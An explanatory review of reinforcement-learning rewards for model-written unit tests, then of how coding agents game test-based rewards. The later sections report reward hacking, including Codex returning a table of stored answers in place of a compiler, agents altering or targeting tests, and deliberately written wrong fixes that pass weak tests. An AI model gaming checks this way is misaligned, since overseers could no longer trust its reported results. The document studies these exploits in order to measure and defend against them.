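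The researchers judged the tests by using them to choose among 32 solutions to each of 945 competition problems. With solutions from the model Qwen3-8B, choosing at random would solve about 8% of the problems. Using tests from a 4-billion-parameter model raised this to 9.8% before UTRL training and 14.9% after it. The benchmark's own tests, which average about 200 per problem, raised it to 20.3%.

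It is less clear how much of the gain comes from rewarding discrimination. In a shorter experiment of 50 training steps, 13.8% of problems were solved with the combined reward, 13.1% with the validity reward alone, and 11.5% with the discrimination reward alone. The difference between the first two is about seven problems.

UTRL also makes the faults harder to find as training goes on. After the researchers trained the solution writer to pass the tests, the share of solutions caught fell from 0.63 to 0.38. Further training of the test writer raised it to 0.45. A third round brought no notable improvement.

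*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, which uses trusted tests instead of a reference solution and counts a solution as correct if it passes all of them. A single model writes both solutions and new tests. If every correct solution passes a new test, the test earns a point for each wrong solution that fails it. Otherwise, it loses a point for each wrong solution that passes it. A test that every solution passes earns zero, as does a test that no solution can pass.

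This reward comes from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that a test is correct, a the probability that a wrong solution passes a correct test, and b the probability that a wrong solution passes an incorrect test. If correct solutions pass exactly the correct tests, they pass a share p of all tests, while wrong solutions pass pa + (1 − p)b. The difference is

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b.

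If μ is positive, correct solutions will almost always pass more tests than wrong ones once there are enough tests. The number of tests needed is roughly proportional to 1/μ².

Wang and colleagues warn that rewarding tests only for accepting correct solutions encourages permissive tests. When they tried this simpler reward for comparison, wrong solutions passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the incorrect ones. With the full reward, wrong solutions passed 36.5% and 9.1%, respectively. If 70% of tests were correct in both cases, the full reward would raise μ from 0.36 to 0.42, and choosing a solution equally reliably would take about a quarter fewer tests.

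Designers haven't settled on how to balance these goals. *ATGen* (2025) gives equal weight to predicting the right output, exposing a faulty program and using the right format.

### Rewarding only new kills

Mutants are easier to obtain than wrong solutions, because a program can make them from any function. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, trained a model to write one test at a time and rewarded each test for killing mutants that had survived the earlier ones. A test in this system can have three outcomes:

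- If it fails on the original program, it earns a large penalty and the attempt ends.
- If it passes but kills nothing new, it earns a penalty that grows exponentially with its position in the suite.
- If it kills new mutants, it earns a reward for each of them, with more for mutants in complicated code, plus a smaller amount for using specific assertions.

The total is divided by the square root of the number of tests, so adding a test raises the result only if the new test's reward is more than about half the average reward of the earlier tests.

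In one example, a function checks whether rotating a list would sort it, and a mutant leaves out the rotation by one place. CodeRM-8B, the verifier that the MIST-RL model started from, wrote a test with the list [3, 4, 5, 1, 2], which the mutant still handles correctly. The trained model wrote a test with [2, 1], which kills the mutant. A coverage reward would not have favored the second list, because the first already runs the loop.

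Training raised the share of mutants killed on HumanEval+ from 45.5% to 74.0%, while the average number of tests fell from 7.6 to 6.1. Without the penalty for redundant tests, suites averaged 14.2 tests. Rewarding all kills instead of only new ones lowered the share of mutants killed to 65.1%.

The improvement in choosing correct programs was much smaller. With ten candidate solutions for each of the 164 problems, the trained model's tests picked a correct one for 80 problems and CodeRM-8B's for 75. With 20 candidates, the figures were 103 and 101. Differences this small could be due to chance. A higher mutation score also doesn't guarantee a better verifier. The larger model Qwen3-14B killed more mutants than CodeRM-8B, 58.7% against 45.5%, but with ten candidates its tests picked a correct solution for fewer problems, 73 against 75.

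### Quality and credit in Ockhamareto

*Ockhamareto* describes a model that writes a whole suite at once. The quality of a suite is

q = 0.2 × (share of tests that pass on the reference) + 0.8 × (mutation score),

or zero if the suite fails to run. Coverage has no weight.

The discount function shows the difference this makes. Suppose each call is a separate test and there are two mutants: one changes 0.9 to 0.8, and the other swaps `>` and `>=`. Suites A, B and D are the same as before, and suite E adds the correct test for an input of 100:

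| Suite | Asserts | Branch coverage | Quality, correct reference | Quality, faulty reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 50 and 180 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| D | 50, 100 and 180 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| E | 50, 90 and 180 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

All four suites have the same coverage. When the reference program is correct, the quality score ranks them sensibly and rewards the boundary test, which adds no coverage. But the suite that asserts the wrong answer scores highest when the faulty program is the reference.

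This formula also penalizes failed assertions less than the reward in CVeDRL does. In a suite of three tests, one wrong test lowers the reward by 0.067, so a risky test is worth including if it is likely enough to kill even a few more mutants. On the main benchmark, only 69% of the trained model's tests passed on the reference, compared with 73% for MIST-RL. A version with 27 billion parameters killed more mutants, but its pass rate was lower, at 60%.

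A single score for a suite doesn't tell the model which tests were useful. The researchers therefore credit each test with the mutants it is the first to kill. In their example, there are 100 mutants, and three passing tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of them. The calculation is:

1. Divide by the number of mutants, which gives 0.40, 0.02 and 0.
2. Subtract the average, 0.14, which gives 0.26, −0.12 and −0.14.
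3. Multiply by a weight of 0.5, which gives 0.13, −0.06 and −0.07.

The training algorithm adds each test's result to the suite's advantage for every token (small piece of text) in that test. This makes the first test more likely relative to the other two, even in a suite that scored well overall. A test that fails on the reference gets a penalty instead of its share of mutants.

The credit depends on the order of the tests. The third test gets the lowest credit because it came last, even if it would have killed all 42 mutants on its own. The researchers accept this bias because they want the most useful tests to come first. In about a third of the training attempts, the software couldn't match the tests to their tokens and used a single score for the suite instead.

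### Results on mutants and real mistakes

The researchers trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B in several ways and tested them on five benchmarks. The main one, ULT, has 2,126 Python library functions. CodeContests uses programming contest problems, and wrong solutions submitted by people take the place of mutants. TestGenEval-Lite comes from real Python projects. Plain GRPO uses the quality score alone, without credit for individual tests or a bonus for small suites. The table gives the percentage of faults caught, with the average number of tests counted in brackets:

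| Benchmark | Untrained | Plain GRPO | MIST-RL | Ockhamareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULT | 14.5 (2.53) | 18.9 (3.43) | 31.3 (4.67) | 49.9 (2.60) |
| HumanEval+ | 69.1 (4.70) | 69.2 (4.60) | 74.5 (4.94) | 81.6 (3.10) |
| MBPP+ | 58.5 (4.68) | 57.9 (4.56) | 64.0 (4.89) | 67.8 (3.12) |
| CodeContests | 11.6 (3.21) | 10.0 (3.10) | 32.4 (4.90) | 44.6 (3.04) |
| TestGenEval-Lite | 16.6 (5.00) | 13.6 (5.00) | 18.4 (5.00) | 23.1 (3.33) |

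The CodeContests result is the most convincing, because the model trained on mutants but was evaluated on mistakes people made. Its tests caught 44.6% of them, compared with 32.4% for MIST-RL. Statement coverage differed less, at 65.8% and 60.6%. The model learned to write tests that run slightly more code and check more of what they run.

The comparison with MIST-RL has some weaknesses. Only the first five tests in each suite counted, although on ULT the other three models usually wrote 12 to 16. MIST-RL also had to write whole suites, but it is designed to write one test at a time. In a separate analysis of 100 functions, the researchers drew 50 suites from each model and compared the best ones at each size. MIST-RL's best suites remained about 20 percentage points below the best from all the models combined, so the five-test limit doesn't explain the whole gap.

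The researchers also chose the training checkpoint for some versions by its mutation score on ULT, which inflates the ULT results. This is another reason the other benchmarks are better evidence.

A mutation reward can achieve very little. Plain GRPO used the same quality score as the full system but gained only 4.4 points on ULT, with no notable gain elsewhere. On CodeContests and TestGenEval-Lite, fault detection fell slightly while coverage rose.

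These small falls aren't strong evidence that training did harm, because the researchers report no repeated training runs or margins of error. If scores for individual functions had a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 200 functions would have a sampling error of about two points. The results show that coverage and fault detection can move in opposite directions, but they can't show that this happens regularly.

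One possible explanation is that the model optimized the easier part of the reward. On TestGenEval-Lite, the share of tests that passed on the reference rose from 47% to 77%. With the benchmark averages, the quality formula gives 0.23 before training and 0.26 afterwards, so the score rose even though the tests caught fewer faults. This is the problem with weighted sums again, although valid tests may also have been easier to learn to write.

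### The bonus for small suites

The researchers' other addition to plain GRPO, a "Pareto gate", compares the eight suites the model writes for a function. One suite dominates another if its quality is at least as high, it has no more tests, and it is strictly better on at least one of the two. Every suite that no other dominates earns a bonus of 0.15, plus up to another 0.15 for having few tests.

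*Ockhamareto* states that a smaller, lower-quality suite is dominated by a larger, better one and earns no bonus. This contradicts the paper's definition of dominance, under which a larger suite can never dominate a smaller one. For example, if one suite has five tests and a quality of 0.9, and another has one test and a quality of 0.3, neither dominates the other, so both earn the bonus.

The weak suite also earns more of the bonus. If the smallest eligible suite gets the full extra 0.15 and the largest gets none, the totals are 1.05 for the strong suite and 0.60 for the weak one. The strong suite still wins, but its lead shrinks from 0.60 to 0.45. If its lead in quality had been less than 0.15, the weak suite would have won. A reward of 0.15 is equivalent to about 19 percentage points of mutation score, so the bonus does set a rate for trading mutation score against extra tests, although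 the researchers say that the gate avoids setting one.

The printed formulas and algorithm also allow suites that contain no tests or fail to run to receive the bonus, even though their quality is zero. No suite with tests can dominate an empty one, so an empty suite could earn the full 0.30. A suite whose tests all pass but kill only 10% of the mutants has a quality of 0.28. If another suite dominated it, it would get no bonus and score less than the empty suite. A suite that fails to run could also earn the bonus if it had fewer tests than all the others.

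The software may exclude such cases even though the paper doesn't mention it. In any event, the model didn't collapse to empty suites. It wrote three tests for most ULT functions, and 85% of its suites were valid. (The average of 2.60 tests in the table seems to count invalid suites as having none, since the model actually wrote 3.02 on average.)

Despite these flaws, the bonus helped. Removing it lowered the mutation score on ULT from 49.9% to 40.0% and raised the average number of tests from 2.60 to 3.21. Removing the credit for individual tests instead lowered the score to 41.2%. Plain GRPO, which has neither, scored 18.9%, so either addition alone raised the score by more than 20 points.

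Part of the benefit may come because shorter suites have fewer chances to go wrong. When the researchers added only the bonus to plain GRPO, the share of tests that passed on the reference rose from 42% to 77%. Doubling the bonus cut the average suite to 2.31 tests but lowered the mutation score to 47.2%. This fits the calculation above, which showed that the bonus can make suites smaller but worse.

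### Why mutation score is still a proxy

Equivalent mutants don't change which test suite for a function gets the highest mutation score. No test can kill them, so they lower every suite's score in the same proportion. But they reduce the weight of the mutation score relative to the other parts of the reward. If half of a function's mutants are equivalent, killing all the others adds 0.4 to the quality score instead of 0.8, while the rewards for passing tests and small suites stay the same. Zhu and colleagues filter out some equivalent mutants with simple rules, such as checking that a changed constant differs from the original.

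Mutants that change something the specification leaves open may be a bigger problem. *LLM-Based Test Generation* gives the example of a sorting function that may return items with equal keys in any order. A test that requires one order would reject some correct programs, but it would also earn a reward for killing a mutant that changes that order. Training on mutants could therefore encourage overly strict tests, which would raise the mutation score.

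Some mutants fail any test that runs the changed line, for example because they crash, so killing them takes little more than covering that line. Mutants also don't resemble some real faults, especially missing code and wrong algorithms. UTRL and CURE avoid this problem by using complete but incorrect solutions. However, language models write these solutions, and their mistakes may differ from those in the code that people want to test.

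Rewarding killed mutants also takes a lot of computation. Training the 4-billion-parameter Ockhamareto model involved scoring about 61,000 suites. The researchers report that preparing the mutants in advance and reusing them cut the time to score a suite from about 110 seconds to one. On a single machine, that would reduce the total scoring time from about 1,900 hours to 17. Running tests still took about 60% of the total training time, and the researchers left functions with more than 500 mutants out of the main evaluation. *RM-RF* (2026) describes a way to use less computation, in which a model predicts whether a test will run, add coverage and kill more mutants, instead of running the test. Training on those predictions would add a second proxy, since killed mutants are already a stand-in for test quality.

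All these rewards also depend on a correct reference, which is a program for MIST-RL, Ockhamareto and UTRL, and a set of tests for CURE. UTRL's test writer sees only the problem description, so it can't copy expected outputs from the code, whereas the Ockhamareto model can because its prompt includes the reference program. But if UTRL's reference program were wrong, the scoring program would still discard every test that exposed the mistake.

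## Do fuller test suites stop coding agents from gaming their reward?

When a model writes software instead of tests, its reward is the share of tests that its program passes. That share is a proxy for the true objective, a program that does everything its specification requires. Coding agents, which write, run and revise programs over many steps, also use test results to decide what to change next. *The Verification Horizon* argues that any check that designers can build is only a proxy for what they intend.

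A test checks only particular inputs, so many different programs can pass the same suite. Suppose a model has to write the discount function from its specification and can see the tests that determine its reward. Here are three programs it might write:

| Program | Visible tests with 50 and 200 | Visible tests with 50, 100 and 200 | Hidden test with 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | passes | passes | passes |
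| Uses `>` instead of `>=` | passes | fails | passes |
| Returns stored answers to the visible tests | passes | passes | fails |

With two visible tests, all three programs earn the full reward. Adding the boundary test lowers the reward for the program with the honest mistake, so a more thorough suite lets fewer wrong programs pass. But the model can just as easily store the answer to that test too, and only a test it hasn't seen exposes this. Measuring code coverage wouldn't help, because the visible tests can run every line of a program that only looks up answers.

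### Visible and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of agents' programs. The benchmark, released in May 2026, has 30 tasks, each requiring a whole program in C, Python or Go. They range in size from a JSON parser, with a reference implementation of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

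Each task comes with a written specification, starter code and two test suites. The agent can run the visible suite, which tests features one at a time, but never sees the held-out suite, which tests them in combination. For an SQL database, the visible tests separately check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. The specification requires support for every combination used in the held-out tests, and the reference implementation passes both suites.

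The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

Δ = s_val − s_test,

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test is the share of held-out tests. A program that passes every visible test and 65% of the held-out ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

This measure can't distinguish gaming from lack of skill. An honest programmer who struggles to make features work together would also have a gap, and a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

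The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode, which ran models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. In each of about 2,000 runs, an outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to write a new version of its code, using one of three strategies. AIDE explores several branches and develops the highest-scoring version, Linear keeps revising a single version, and Autoresearch does the same but retains the best version so far. The researchers did not train the models, so the pressure to game the tests came from revising and selecting programs, much as in best-of-n sampling.

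Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, but held-out scores varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between the two was roughly 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some gap. Since visible scores were nearly the same for all models, this trend comes almost entirely from differences in held-out scores, which greater skill could explain as well as less gaming could.

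Gaps also grew with task length. The largest was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length, though the fit was loose (R² = 0.21).

Longer programs are harder to write, but they also had fewer tests for their size. The short tasks had an average of 53 visible tests and the long ones had 54, even though the long programs had about nine times as much code. That is about ten tests per thousand lines for the short tasks and one for the long ones.

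### What agents did to pass

When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the parts didn't share the information they needed to work together. One SQL database built this way passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

The most extreme exploit came from Codex on the C compiler task. It produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers instead of a compiler, and the table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests, which served as the proxy, so the held-out score fell from 43% to zero.

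More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse. An earlier study by the same team found a similar pattern when agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The proxy was the program's speed on its own, and the real goal was to speed up the training of a whole model. The gap in success rates between the two grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

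The team also tried having the model review its own work for signs of gaming whenever its score improved. On the graphics chip tasks, this reduced the share of cases with a proxy gain but no real gain from 78.5% to 59.1%, but on a set of algorithm problems, the share rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### Three levels of visible tests

Zhao and colleagues gave agents three versions of the visible tests and kept the held-out suite the same. One version had the usual tests of single features, another added tests that combine features, and the fullest added combinations about as difficult as those in the held-out suite. "Coverage" here means how many combinations of specified features the tests exercise, not how much code they run.

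The results varied by task. For the SQL database, adding combinations reduced the gap from 35 points to 9. This task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points. The improvement therefore amounts to about three tests per run. For the C compiler, fuller visible tests widened the gap by 25 points. On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed.

The researchers suggest that fuller tests help when an agent can make features work together but has had no incentive to. If combining them is too difficult, the extra tests place conflicting demands on closely connected code, and the agent struggles to satisfy them all.

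This better explains why a gap might persist than why it would grow. An agent that struggles with the visible tests should also score lower on them, which would narrow the gap. For the gap to widen, the agent would have to pass the extra tests in ways that don't carry over to the held-out ones, for example by handling each extra test as a special case.

The change could also be due to chance. AIDE runs on the compiler task had gaps from 0 to 99 points, with a median of 55. Unless the researchers averaged many runs, a few more runs that produced tables of stored answers could raise the average by 25 points. Fewer runs that failed every test could have the same effect, because a compiler that passes 60% of the visible tests and 30% of the held-out ones has a larger gap than one that passes none, even though it is a better compiler.

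The visible tests may also have left out a behavior that the held-out suite checks. Of the 299 held-out tests for the compiler, 61 check that it rejects invalid programs. Adding more valid programs to the visible suite, in any combination, gives an agent no reason to make the compiler reject invalid ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program, under human supervision. Its development relied on a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs that doesn't test whether a compiler rejects invalid code. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, and nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs. An omission like this could account for up to 20 points of a gap between visible and held-out scores. But if the omission was the same at all three levels, it can't explain why the gap grew.

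### Weak tests in training environments

An environment for training coding models is a set of tasks with tests that supply the reward. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined how often such tests accept wrong code. The main audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. Each task has a problem description, tests and a reference fix.

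Rajan had a language model write up to three wrong fixes for each task that would still pass the tests. The model saw the description, the tests and the start of the reference fix. Because a fix that passes may simply be right, Rajan compared the text of each passing fix with the reference, then ran both on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if its tests accepted a fix that behaved differently from the reference. The table gives averages over three runs for Sonnet 5.5 and the result of one run for Sonnet 4:

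| Attacking model | Hackable tasks (%) | Fix differs on a case in the description (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8 | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference fix hidden | 32.0 | 10.2 |

The last column is the stricter measure, since a fix can differ from the reference and still be acceptable. The rates depend heavily on the attacker, so tests that seem adequate against one model may fail against a stronger one. When the model couldn't see the reference, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the reference fix. All 49 tasks came from two projects, which limits how far the percentages apply elsewhere.

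A model in training isn't usually asked to cheat, so Rajan also checked ordinary attempts that other researchers had used as training data because they passed the tests. Of 873 attempts from the SWE-smith collection, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on a case in the description. A model reviewed these and judged 60, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes. The share judged wrong was 5.4% for another training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% for Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. Some of the wrong fixes handled only the exact case in the test, and others dropped security checks that no test covered.

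These rates are much lower than those under deliberate attack, but they show that weak tests reward wrong code even when nobody asks for wrong code. Language models made all the final judgements, and the audit didn't measure how training on the wrong fixes affects a model.

Benchmark success rates are a poor way to find weak tests. Across 134 sets of published results, models' success rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But the difference was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for all tasks whose tests Sonnet 5.5 could pass by any means, so most of it probably reflects how easy the tests were to pass.

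### Repairs that held up

Rajan then had a language model write extra tests to block the wrong fixes. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 62% failed on the reference fix, so adding those tests would have penalised correct work.

Another model judged whether each new test blocked the exploit it targeted. Of the 61 positive verdicts that running the tests could check, only 31 were right. In one run, the judge classed seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Adding a gate that discarded tests the reference solution failed raised the confirmed number to two. That may understate the gate's value, because a file error made most of that run's tests target the wrong versions of the exploits.

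In the repairs that worked, Rajan's software ran each new test on both the reference and the wrong fix, and the test was kept only if the reference passed and the wrong fix failed. This produced tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data and for all nine in Nvidia's.

A test written in response to a wrong fix is only certain to block that fix. On eight tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, the new tests rejected 31 of 437 fixes that had passed the original tests. Twelve of the 31 were already known to be wrong. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, which could also be wrong or could be correct fixes that the new tests are too strict to accept.

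Even extensive repairs can leave a benchmark exploitable. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of 731 tasks, yet Rajan found exploits for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the revised benchmark. Terminal-Bench 4.1 did better, with exploits for 2 of 62 tasks.

Attacks also miss some weaknesses in graders. For 40 scientific tasks, Rajan altered the reference's correct outputs, much as mutation analysis alters correct code, and ran the altered outputs through each task's grader. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, although the earlier one-attempt attacks had not succeeded on any of those five tasks.

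### Detecting exploits

Designers can also look for exploits in the record of what an agent did. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, January 2026) tested how well language models do this. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 records of coding sessions, 268 of which contain an exploit. Claude generated the records and software engineers checked them. The exploits fall into 54 types, including altering tests, targeting specific test cases and inflating coverage.

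The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it judged each record alone and 63% when it could compare several. The F1 score accounts for both missed exploits and false alarms, and random guessing on an evenly divided set would score about 50%. Some models were too cautious. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when it judged records alone, but it missed most of the exploits.

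Once the models detected an exploit, they were fairly good at identifying its type if it involved tampering with tests, but poor if it depended on context, such as leaked information or misuse of tools. They also did worse when more of the records they were comparing contained exploits. That could be a problem during training, because a model that has learned an exploit may use it in most of its attempts at a task.

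*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants weaknesses in tasks so that software can detect, without relying on a judge, when an agent exploits one. This measures how often agents cheat when they have the chance, but it can't find weaknesses that nobody planted.

Current cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) covers 25 scenarios and counts other cheating besides gaming tests. In it, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from the same tests.

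What agents know about the scoring may also affect whether they cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with six frontier models in which agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see their teammates' work, 33% cheated.
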